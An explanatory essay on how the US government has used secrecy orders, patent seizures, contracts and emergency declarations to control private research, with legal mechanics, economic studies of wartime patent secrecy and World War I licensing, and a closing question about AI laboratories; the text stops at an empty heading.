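# How governments have controlled private research in national emergencies, and what would fit AI laboratories

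## What does it mean for a government to control private research in an emergency?

Governments sometimes use legal force or money to control scientific work that belongs to someone else. Since the United States entered the First World War in 1917, federal officials have kept inventions secret, taken over patents, paid university laboratories to work on weapons, and required laboratories to register before keeping certain pathogens. Some of these actions depended on a war or a declared national emergency, while others rest on ordinary law that officials can use at any time.

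Artificial intelligence has revived the question. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, largely with private money, and politicians have begun to talk about them in terms of an emergency. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law, because only the president can make such a declaration. According to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*, Michael, a senior Defense Department official on President Trump's "super intelligence" task force, has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. The executive branch already holds those tools, while Sanders wants Congress to pass a new statute.

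### Four aims and six levers

Private research means research that firms, universities and individual inventors carry out in their own laboratories, as opposed to research by federal employees in federal laboratories. The definition depends on who owns the laboratory, not who funds the work. A university group on a federal grant therefore still does private research, though the grant gives the government leverage that it lacks over a company spending its shareholders' money.

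"Control" can mean several things. A government may want to learn what a private laboratory is doing, keep its results secret so that an enemy cannot use them, direct its work toward a goal such as a weapon or a vaccine, or stop the work.

A government can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A firm that keeps its invention secret can go on improving it, and a firm that reports to officials every month may still publish whatever it likes. Directing research takes the most goodwill from researchers, because officials can order a chemist not to publish but cannot order her to have a good idea. Stopping research takes less goodwill but more inspection, because officials have to know where the work is being done. Whatever its final aim, a government therefore often has to find out first what research is under way.

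American law gives the government six main tools for these purposes. Secrecy rules forbid people to disclose what they know; the government can place a secrecy order on a single patent application or, under the Atomic Energy Act, treat a whole field of knowledge as secret. Seizure transfers a patent or company to the government, and is called vesting when the owner is an enemy national. Through contracts, the government buys work on terms the laboratory accepts. Compulsion makes a firm do something it has not agreed to do, such as fill a rated order, a government contract that the supplier must put ahead of its other orders. Licensing bans an activity for anyone without a permit, so officials can inspect permit holders and exclude everyone else. Funding conditions attach rules to public money and bind only the laboratories that take it.

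Most levers can serve more than one aim. A contract can both direct research and require that it stay secret, and a license can let officials learn about the work or stop it. But an official who has power only over secrecy can stop a laboratory from disclosing its work, not from continuing it.

### Emergency powers and standing powers

An emergency power is a legal authority that applies only after a declaration of war or national emergency. A standing power needs no declaration, even if Congress first passed it in wartime. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) makes the same distinction between authorities that are continuously available to the president and those that "remain dormant until the President formally declares a national emergency." Its example of a continuously available authority is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950,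 the first year of the Korean War.

Declaring an emergency does not give the president a general power to act. Goitein (2025) stresses in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that emergency powers come mainly from Congress, not the Constitution. Nor do these powers override constitutional rights. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's attempt to take over the country's steel mills during a labor dispute in the Korean War. The majority held that his power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Justice Robert Jackson added a scale that lawyers still use, in which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The same scale would apply to a president who wanted to take over a private laboratory.

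For most of the twentieth century, the United States had no fixed procedure for declaring or ending a national emergency. In 1973 a Senate committee began studying how to end the emergency Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War, and found that three others were also in force: Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two that Richard Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Its staff searched a computerized copy of the federal code for phrases like "national defense" and "invasion" and identified 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) wrote in its final report that a majority of living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

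The result was the U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which still governs the process. It works like this:

1. The president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. The president names the provisions of law that he or his officers will use. Until he does so, the declaration activates nothing.
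3. The emergency lapses after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. He can do this every year without limit.
4. The emergency ends early if the president proclaims its end or if Congress enacts a joint resolution to end it. Every six months each house must "meet to consider a vote" on the question, which is a weaker duty than a duty to vote.

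The Act does not define an emergency. Scholars have proposed definitions, such as the constitutional lawyer Edward Corwin's view that emergencies are conditions too unstable or too rare for fixed rules to handle. Research that has advanced in public for years would fit that description badly, but the Act does not require the president to meet Corwin's definition.

Ending an emergency against the president's wishes is harder than the text suggests. Congress originally planned to use a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled this method unconstitutional in 1983, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In effect, Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). A joint resolution did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed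 it. The emergency over Iran is more typical. President Carter declared it in November 1979, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025. It is the oldest of the 91 declarations in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026.

Courts are more willing to decide whether a statute allows a president's action than whether an emergency exists. Diamond writes that they often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question and decline to review it, and nearly 100 statutory provisions require only that an emergency be declared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Trump's claim that a 1977 emergency economic powers law let him impose sweeping tariffs. A laboratory under an emergency order will therefore usually have a better legal argument if it claims that the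 statute doesn't authorize the order, since arguing that no emergency exists will usually fail.

Many wartime tools outlived their wars partly because Congress habitually delegated authority without setting an end date, according to a U.S. Senate history of emergency powers. They also lasted because nobody ended the underlying emergencies. Truman's declaration over Korea was still in force during the Vietnam War, two decades later.

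Presidents also found new uses for old statutes. Congress wrote the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close American banks. The Congressional Research Service calls his authority to do so somewhat questionable, but Congress backed him three days later. According to Elsea's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, the 1917 act had become the main instrument for sanctions by the Cold War, and presidents had used it to seize assets, restrict exports and limit investment abroad. Congress did not confine the act's financial powers to declared wars until 1977, when it created a substitute for peacetime emergencies in the same bill.

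Congress also deliberately made some wartime controls permanent, including those on patent secrecy and atomic energy. The yearly expiry in the National Emergencies Act is the best-known safeguard against permanent emergency, but it doesn't apply to powers that never needed a declaration, including several that matter most to researchers. Conversely, presidents declared emergencies six times between 1983 and 2001 to keep export control regulations in force, and Trump renewed the last of these emergencies in August 2025.

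### A short timeline, 1917 to 2026

- 1917: President Wilson issues the first modern proclamation of national emergency, on shipping. Congress passes the Trading with the Enemy Act, under which the government takes over enemy-owned patents, and a first wartime law on patent secrecy.
- 1921: Congress ends Wilson's emergency along with other war measures.
- 1933: Roosevelt closes the banks under the 1917 statute.
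- 1939–1941: Roosevelt proclaims a "limited" and then an "unlimited" emergency, and creates the Office of Scientific Research and Development to contract with private laboratories.
- 1946: The Atomic Energy Act places nuclear research under federal control.
- 1950: Truman declares an emergency over Korea. Congress passes the Defense Production Act.
- 1952: The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 becomes law and makes patent secrecy a standing power. The Supreme Court rules against the steel seizure.
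- 1976: Congress passes the National Emergencies Act. The National Institutes of Health issues safety rules for recombinant DNA research that bind the institutions it funds.
- 2000: The Commerce Department relaxes export controls on encryption software after years of dispute.
- 2002: Congress requires laboratories that possess select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, to register with the government, whoever pays for the work.
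- 2020: Trump declares an emergency over Covid-19, and his administration starts Operation Warp Speed to hasten vaccines.
- 2023: The Covid-19 emergency ends in April. In October Biden's executive order on AI amends an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.
- 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.
- 2026: The Supreme Court rejects the emergency tariffs in February. In December Sanders makes his speech. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has been in a Senate committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

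### Five tests

A patent order and a vaccine contract have little in common, which makes it hard to say which of them worked better. Asking the same five things about each helps:

- Reach: did the tool bind private laboratories?
- Speed: was it in force before the research moved on?
- Effect: did it hide, redirect, hasten or stop the work?
- Cost: what else did it damage?
- Exit: did it end when the emergency did?

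Effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires guessing what the laboratory would have done otherwise, and secret work leaves little public record. Exit is harder to judge under standing powers, because no declaration expires. The test in those cases is whether officials lifted the restriction once the danger that justified it had passed. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risk could make officials comfortable with emergency powers before any emergency occurs. It would then probably be unclear when the emergency had ended, because it had no clear beginning.

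To see how the tests work, suppose a country goes to war in January. Three private laboratories are working on a paint that makes aircraft hard to see on radar: a company with a navy contract, a university group with a government grant, and a family firm that pays for its own research. In June the government bans anyone who receives public money for such work from publishing it or discussing it with outsiders.

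The rule covers the navy contractor and the university group but not the family firm. It also comes too late to keep the key ingredient secret, because the family firm found it in March and described it in a trade magazine in May. The rule does hide whatever the two funded laboratories discover after June, but it slows their work, because they can no longer compare notes and spend the autumn repeating the same failed experiment. It also harms the people who obey it. A doctoral student cannot publish her thesis, and the contractor loses a shipyard customer because it cannot explain its own product. The war ends two years later, but the rule has no end date and stays in force for another six years, until the former student writes to ask about it and an official lifts it.

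If the rule had come in February, it would have been early enough, because nobody had found the ingredient yet. But the family firm, which is outside the rule, would still have found it in March and published it in May, and the enemy would have read the magazine. One laboratory outside the rule is enough to defeat secrecy, however early the rule arrives. If the government had wanted the paint sooner and had not much cared who knew about it, the family firm's freedom would have done no harm, and a generous contract with any one of the three might have been enough.

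## How do patent secrecy orders work, and what did they do to the firms that received them?

The publication ban in the radar-paint example failed because it bound only laboratories that took public money. A patent secrecy order can also bind the family firm. Officials can issue one without a contract with the firm, a declared emergency or a court's permission, but only if somebody applies for a patent.

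To get a patent, an inventor publishes a description full enough for others to copy the invention. In return, the government lets her stop others from making or selling it for a number of years. While a secrecy order is in force, the government withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention except as the order allows.

### From a war measure to a permanent law

Congress first gave the Patent Office the power to issue secrecy orders in October 1917. The office could use it when publishing an invention might "endanger the successful prosecution of the war" (quoted in Daniel Gross, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, 2019). The power lapsed when the fighting ended.

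Congress revived patent secrecy orders on July 1, 1940, after the fall of France and seventeen months before Pearl Harbor. At first, an inventor who broke an order lost only his patent rights. In August 1941, Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. It also closed a gap that had let inventors file abroad first, disclosing an invention before any American official had read about it.

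During the war, patent examiners sent any application that touched on national defense to a special division, where staff from four agencies read it. One agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office could lift one, which took two to six months. The inventor could not appeal, but he could "tender" the invention, meaning offer it to the government for its own use, and seek payment later if his patent was granted. Gross knows of only a handful of such claims, few of them successful. Tenders also helped the government, because the experts who read applications for the War Department had sworn not to pass on what they learned. Without a tender, a useful weapon could remain in the files, unavailable to the Army.

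On August 30, 1945, a new Commissioner of Patents called the agencies together and gave them 90 days to list the inventions they still wanted kept secret. On November 30, he cancelled the orders on all other inventions. Fewer than 800 of the more than 11,000 orders were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions. Two applications for cryptographic inventions stayed secret until 2000.

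The 1940 law remained in force after the program, until the Second World War emergency formally ended in 1952. By then Congress had replaced it with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which President Truman signed in February 1952. The new act kept the old restrictions and penalties but also applied in peacetime, made secrecy orders expire yearly, and allowed appeals.

### One application, step by step

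Suppose a small company with no government contract invents a better underwater microphone and applies for a patent. Its application goes through these steps:

1. Patent Office staff check it against lists of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply. They do this for every application except the government's own, which the agencies review themselves.
2. If the Commissioner of Patents believes that publication "might" harm national security, he opens the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other agencies that the president has designated. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgment.
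3. An agency decides whether publication "would be detrimental to the national security." If it decides so, the Commissioner must issue an order; he has no discretion to refuse.
4. The Patent Office notifies the company and withholds both the patent and the publication of the application.

These rules come from the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, which does not define detriment and leaves that judgment to the agency. If the government has a property interest in an invention, the agency needs only to believe that publication "might" do harm. For other inventions, it must believe that publication "would" do harm. This gives private inventors slightly more protection, although nobody outside the government can check how agencies apply the standard.

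There are three types of secrecy order, and *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (USPTO, 1991) explains how agencies choose among them. A type 1 order covers unclassified information that export law already controls. The owner may make and sell the invention in the United States and sell it abroad with an export license. A type 2 order covers classified information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department, and the owner must handle the application like any other classified document. A type 3 order covers equally sensitive information whose owner has no such agreement, and it forbids any further disclosure without specific approval.

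The underwater-microphone company would probably get a type 3 order, the tightest kind, because it has no government customer. A navy contractor with the same microphone could at least discuss it with other cleared contractors.

While the order is in force, the patent office continues to examine the application but does not grant a patent, so a company can learn that its invention qualifies for one without receiving it. An order lasts a year, and the office must renew it for another year whenever the agency that requested it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on renewals.

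A secrecy order in force during a war lasts without renewal until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Truman's Korean emergency was still in force in the early 1970s, so no order needed renewal for the act's first two decades. Read literally, the same provision would keep every order in force today without renewal, because the emergency over Iran declared in 1979 has not ended. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) nevertheless describes yearly renewal as the rule. This is probably because, under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration now activates only the provisions that the president names.

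The company can't avoid the order by filing abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to file for a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since an American filing. The patent office treats each American application as a request for a license, so most applicants hardly notice the rule. But while a secrecy order is in force, the office can't grant the license unless the agency that requested the order agrees. An inventor who files abroad without a license can lose the American patent, and one who does so willfully commits a crime.

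The criminal penalties are still the ones Congress set in 1941. They apply to anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, which forfeits the company's claims against the government.

An owner who objects to a secrecy order has the right to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office. The owner may also petition the Patent Office to lift or loosen the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defense agency, which decides it. The Patent Office expects only five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty to modify one or permit a disclosure.

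The company can also claim compensation, both for the damage the order did and for any government use of the invention, once the patent office has told it that only the secrecy order stands in the way of a patent. Under the U.S. Code, the agency that asked for the order hears the claim first. If the two sides can't settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it thinks fair, and the company may sue for the rest. For example, if the agency puts the loss at $400,000, it can pay at most $300,000, and the company must persuade a court that it deserves more, which will be hard when nobody has been allowed to sell the product.

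### How many orders there are

The public knows the number of orders mainly because the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, has obtained the Patent Office's yearly figures under the Freedom of Information Act and collected them in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The figures are for federal fiscal years, which end on September 30.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
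|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures in the 2025 row are secondhand. The first three come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a web page dated June 2024 that must have been updated since, and the John Doe figure comes from *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript. Both are weak sources, but the totals are consistent with the official count for the year before (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543).

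Secrecy orders are rare. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, so roughly one in 4,700 led to an order. During the Second World War, about one in 25 did. The program also involves only a few dozen of the office's 10,000 or so employees, according to a former Commissioner of Patents' court declaration reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership While Lawsuit* (2025).

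The number of orders in force has grown by 13 percent since 2018, mostly because officials lift so few. They rescinded 81 from 2020 to 2024, while about 6,000 were in force. Rescission may also come too late to matter. The Patent Office told the Federation of American Scientists that it had no record of a patent on any of the inventions it released in 2018.

The jump in 2024 came largely from the Navy and the Air Force, which together asked for 281 of the 356 new orders. Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The table shows no new John Doe orders, the kind that silence people who never worked for the government, which suggests that the 2024 orders fit this pattern. But the same table lists 102 new type 3 orders for that year, and in 1991 the Patent Office said that type 3 was for inventions with no known government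 interest. Either the agencies now use type 3 more widely or the John Doe count is unreliable. The federation calls John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they are a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens.

### What the wartime orders did

Current orders are too few and too secret to show what secrecy does to a firm. The wartime program is easier to study because officials hid thousands of inventions and then released nearly all of them at once. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the archives of three agencies to identify 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications placed under secrecy orders. He compared the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979 with other patents from the same technical class and filing year, including 13,131 that reviewers had considered for secrecy and cleared. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret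 after 1945.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and counted how often they turned up in later patents and in the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were used no more than new words from open ones. Use of the secret patents' words then jumped and stayed higher through at least 1955. In the scanned books, use of words from patents that reviewers had cleared did not jump in this way.

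This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it doesn't show what enemy spies learned, which wouldn't appear in published sources. It also doesn't separate the effect of the patent orders from that of ordinary military classification, which hid much of the same technology.

Secrecy orders made firms less likely to patent in the affected field after the war. Gross studied patent owners who had been active in a field before 1940 and had received at least one wartime order there. An owner whose wartime filings were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–1950 than an owner with almost none secret, after allowing for their records in the early 1930s. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–1960. For owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap in 1946–1950 was 67 points. Contractors of the wartime Office of Scientific Research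 and Development showed no detectable change.

Some firms stopped patenting altogether. Among owners whose prewar patents were all in one field, those with every wartime filing under a secrecy order were 61 percentage points less likely to patent anything in the late 1940s. Unlike diversified companies, these specialists had no other product line to move their engineers to.

The end of the war may explain some of this, since a firm with many secret filings was doing war-related work and might have dropped it in 1946 anyway. Gross partly guards against this by keeping only owners who had patented in the field before the war, and he finds no significant difference between heavily and lightly affected owners in 1935–1939. The contractors also did war work and didn't leave, which is reassuring. But the orders weren't assigned at random, so some doubt remains.

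Patent counts can't show whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real loss of research is more likely. He argues that if firms had switched to trade secrets, large firms should have reacted more strongly than small ones, but they reacted less strongly.

The effect on other people's inventions is harder to measure. Researchers usually count citations, the references in a later patent to earlier related ones. Reviewers had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so patents that had been under orders later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Simple averages would therefore make secrecy look like a benefit.

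Gross gets around this by using the date of filing. An inventor who filed in late 1940 could be silent for five years, while one who filed in spring 1945 was free within months. If long silence discourages follow-on work, early secret patents should do worse against their contemporaries than late ones do:

gap in a given year = chance that a secret patent is ever cited − chance that a reviewed and cleared patent is ever cited

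effect of longer secrecy = gap for 1940 filings − gap for 1945 filings

For owners who were not government contractors, the gap was −6.5 percentage points in 1940 and +6.4 points in 1945. Longer secrecy therefore lowered a patent's chance of being cited by about 12.9 points, compared with an average of 86 percent across the sample. The comparison works only if reviewers chose inventions by the same standard throughout the war. Gross found no sign in the reviewers' papers that the standard changed, and patent length, which correlates with later citations, also stayed stable. Owners' citations of their own patents showed no effect, as expected, because an order doesn't hide an invention from the firm that made it.

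The result disappears in the full sample because patents by government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, show no effect. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so follow-on patents from before then are missing. Gross checked the result by counting how often new words in patent titles were reused, which doesn't depend on citations, and got a similar answer from a small sample. The damage seems to have been temporary. Inventors who filed three or four years after a secret patent were less likely to build on it if it had been kept secret for a long time, but the difference faded for later inventors.

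The evidence on commercial use comes mostly from Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company that received the most secrecy orders. Gross searched its product catalogs for 572 word stems from wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. He can't tell whether customers were left without a product they needed, since another product may have done the same job.

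Firms also worried about foreign rivals. National Cash Register stood to lose British patent rights unless it pursued an application that its American secrecy order forbade. These harms to individual firms do not prove that the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Why filing matters

Suppose two engineers, Rivera and Cole, don't know each other. In March, each finds the same way to make a microphone that picks up submarines from twice as far away. Neither has ever taken government money.

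Rivera applies for a patent on a microphone in April. In July the Navy finds that publication would harm national security, and the Patent Office sends her a type 3 secrecy order. She can keep improving the microphone, but she can't show it to the investor who was going to pay for a workshop. If she tells him about it, she risks prison. She may eventually win compensation.

Cole chooses to keep his microphone a trade secret. He tells only his two employees, who have signed confidentiality agreements, and does not apply for a patent. No official reads about the microphone, so no agency can make a finding about it. In September he decides he would rather have fame than secrecy and describes the whole design at a conference. He has not violated the Invention Secrecy Act, because he has received no order and has never heard of Rivera's. Her order stays in force until an official lifts it, even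 though her silence no longer protects anything.

Cole would also need a license to file for a patent abroad, and export controls might apply if he sold the design to a foreign buyer. If he had invented something useful for producing nuclear material, the Atomic Energy Act would have required him to report it within 180 days unless he applied for a patent. Most inventions don't have to be reported, and keeping one as a trade secret puts it beyond the Patent Office's reach.

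At the August 1945 meeting that ended the wartime program, several officials worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. Companies made the same objection in 2012, when the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions.

Some firms already avoid patents for their own reasons. SpaceX, the rocket company, has said that Chinese competitors would use its patents as a recipe book. An AI laboratory that keeps its training methods as trade secrets is in Cole's position, and the Patent Office has no applications for those methods to screen.

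## What happened when the government seized enemy-owned patents and laboratories?

Unlike a secrecy order, which leaves the inventor as owner, a seizure takes ownership away from the enemy owner, and American firms may then get to use the invention. The United States seized inventions from German companies in both world wars, and economists have studied how the World War I seizures affected research in both countries.

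### How the 1917 act worked

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on October 6, 1917, six months after the United States entered World War I. The act put enemy property in the country under a new official, the Alien Property Custodian. Enemy status depended on where an owner did business as well as on nationality, so a company in occupied Belgium could count as an enemy.

The power over patents grew in steps:

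1. In October 1917 the president gained the power to license Americans to use enemy-owned patents. The Custodian could look after enemy property but could sell it only to prevent waste.
2. In March 1918 Congress let the Custodian sell the property as if he owned it. He had to hold a public auction for American bidders, unless the president gave reasons for doing otherwise.
3. On November 4, 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress authorized him to seize the patents themselves.

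So most American firms that got German patents this way got them after the fighting stopped. By February 1919 the Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, was administering enemy property worth more than $500 million.

Chemistry was the most important field. German firms had received 70 percent of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, and the same branch of chemistry produced dyes, medicines, explosives and poison gas. The British blockade had cut off the supply of German dyes in 1915.

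### The Chemical Foundation

Palmer did not want to auction the chemical patents because a speculator might buy them and leave them unused. In February 1919 his staff set up a private corporation, the Chemical Foundation, to buy the patents and license them to American firms on equal terms. Chemical and dye companies funded the foundation but had no say in running it. Trustees chosen at Palmer's direction held all the votes, and dividends could not exceed 6 percent.

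Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian, signed the patents over to the Foundation while he was also its president. By 1921 the Foundation held 4,764 patents, along with hundreds of trademarks and copyrights. It had paid $271,850 in all, or less than $60 per patent. It licensed the patents below market rates and still collected nearly $700,000 in royalties.

The government later sued to undo its own sale. It claimed that manufacturers had conspired to get the patents cheaply, to keep a monopoly they had built up during the war, and had deceived the president and the Custodian. Two lower courts found no conspiracy or fraud. In 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale without dissent. It assumed that the price was far below the patents' value and that the same men had acted for buyer and seller, but held that neither made the sale void, because the men had no financial interest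 in the Foundation and the president had approved the arrangement as a war measure. The justices also declined to review whether the official reasons for a private sale were sound. The German owners had no right to compensation, although the Court assumed that the price would have been too low if the owners had been American.

### Why a patent was not enough

American firms that obtained German patents often could not make the products from the published descriptions. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) describes several cases. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody who remained knew how to run the machines.

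Some German firms had deliberately left the important parts out of their patents. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives, detailed the temperatures and pressures but omitted which catalysts to use and how to prepare them. American firms took nearly a decade to copy the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent.

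Du Pont, which eventually took 234 licenses, had more help than most. In 1916 it made a deal with Levinstein, a British firm that had bought a German company's confiscated plant in Britain and learned from it how to make indigo. Even so, Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The company lacked experienced dye chemists and the many small tricks they learned on the job, which no patent described.

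Du Pont recruited dye experts from Germany. In early 1921 German authorities issued warrants for four chemists and dye experts who had left Bayer under contract to Du Pont, accusing them of taking formulas. According to LearnChemE, a fairly weak source because it is a collection of teaching material, Du Pont struggled with dyes at first and succeeded with the help of British and German experts. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from these hires, because Du Pont had also been experimenting for years. A recession slowed that work, and the dye research team's payroll fell from 565 to 217 in the second half of 1920.

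### Did American chemists invent more?

Moser and Voena tested whether the licenses helped American invention. They counted nearly 129,000 American patents in 19 classes of chemistry from 1875 to 1939. The patent office divides these classes into 7,248 narrow subclasses, and American firms had licensed at least one enemy patent in 336 of them. Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting by American inventors in those 336 subclasses with the change in the rest. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all of chemistry equally, such as better university training.

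American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed subclass than they otherwise would have. That sounds tiny, but the average subclass had only 0.62 a year, so it is an increase of about a quarter. (Moser and Voena's summary figure is 20 percent.)

The increase first became statistically detectable in patents granted in 1927 and reached full strength only in the early 1930s. A patent took about three years to go from application to grant, so most of the new work began around 1929, when most of the licenses were at least seven years old. Du Pont's record also suggests that firms had to learn by making the products. One more license held by Du Pont raised its patenting in a subclass about four times as much as one more license held by another firm.

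American firms chose which patents to license, so the licensed fields might have grown anyway. Moser and Voena offer three pieces of evidence against this. First, American firms mostly licensed where they were weak. Before the war, Americans had received half the patents in the subclasses they later licensed, compared with 85 percent in all the subclasses where enemy patents were on offer. Second, estimates based on all the patents on offer, licensed or not, also showed a gain. Third, French chemists, who also lagged behind the Germans but could not get licenses, did not patent more in the same subclasses.

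The French comparison does not rule out tariffs as an explanation. American tariffs protected American chemists but not French ones, and they probably helped most where the Germans had been strongest, which is where the licenses were. But Moser and Voena also looked at indigo alone, where every American inventor had the same tariff and the same high prices, and licensed subclasses still gained more than unlicensed ones. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Many patents appear in several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main subclass, the gain from having any license fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant, though the gain from each additional license remained significant.

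### Did the German firms invent less?

The usual argument against seizing patents is that inventors who expect to lose their inventions will stop inventing. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, tested this on firms whose patents were seized. They collected 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany, all applied for between 1900 and 1930, and sorted them into 212 fields. In 101 of these fields, American firms had licensed at least one German-owned U.S. patent.

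German inventors' average applications per field and year were:

| | Up to 1918 | After 1918 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with licensing | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| Other fields | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

The two changes differ by 5.72 − 0.49 = 5.23 patents a year. Some of that difference reflects fields that were growing everywhere, so Baten and colleagues also adjusted for the number of foreign inventors' patents in each field. This reduced the difference to 2.97 patents a year, still a 28 percent rise over the earlier average.

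Baten and colleagues then compared the 50 German firms whose patents Americans had licensed with 4,764 other German firms. In the working paper, the 50 firms increased their patenting in the affected fields by 91 percent more than the others did. This figure is fragile because the largest German chemical companies combined into IG Farben at the end of 1924, and the economists had to use a formula to divide its later patents among the original members. When they used data only up to 1924, the increase was 35 percent. *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017), the version published two years later, gives 30 percent.

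Some of the extra patents were probably defensive, meant more to block rivals than to protect something valuable. Germany charged a yearly fee that rose over time, so owners tended to let weak patents lapse. When Baten and colleagues counted only patents that owners had kept up for at least five years, the increase measured by field was 17 percent.

Baten and colleagues think competition explains the result. German firms that had relied on their patents suddenly faced American rivals and had to invent something better, and the rise was largest in fields that had previously had little competition. It probably also helped that the Germans lost only their American patents, so their home market was still protected, and that they could treat the seizure as a single wartime event. Moser and Voena suspect that the harm to inventors is small only if licensing is a one-time response to an emergency,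 so a government that seized patents every few years might get a different result.

### The Second World War

The Custodian's office had become notorious in the 1920s, partly because of a scandal over the return of $7 million of American Metal Company stock to its German owner. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt wanted direct control of the office, according to *U.S. Alien Property Custodian patent documents* (White, 2007). But the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, acted first and targeted General Aniline and Film in January 1942.

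This time the government kept the patents. A wartime press report, *Foe Patents Go to U. S. Plants*, said that the Custodian, Leo Crowley, would license them to any legitimate manufacturer, giving priority to war production. Crowley expected to hold more than 50,000, but his office eventually took title to about 46,000 patents, applications and unpatented inventions, roughly one in twenty of the unexpired patents in the country. Many belonged to people in countries that Germany had occupied.

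In 1943 the Custodian also published the enemy patent applications he had seized, before any patents had been granted on them (USPTO, *Alien Property Custodian Publications*, 2015). At the time, the Patent Office was keeping thousands of American inventors' applications secret.

General Aniline and Film made dyes and photographic film in the United States, and American officials believed that IG Farben controlled it through a Swiss holding company. The National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)* show that the Custodian took 460,448 shares of one class of its stock and 2,050,000 of another. Taking shares, unlike taking patents, gave the government a working company, with its factories, laboratories and most of the people who knew how to run them. The government did not need to find an American firm that could learn the work, as it had needed to in 1919.

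Giving up the dye and film company was much harder for the government than seizing it. The Swiss company Interhandel said that it was neutral and wanted its stock back, and Switzerland took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In 1959 the court declined to rule because Interhandel had not finished its case in the American courts. The government did not sell its shares until 1965, twenty years after the war ended.

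### What replaced it in 1977

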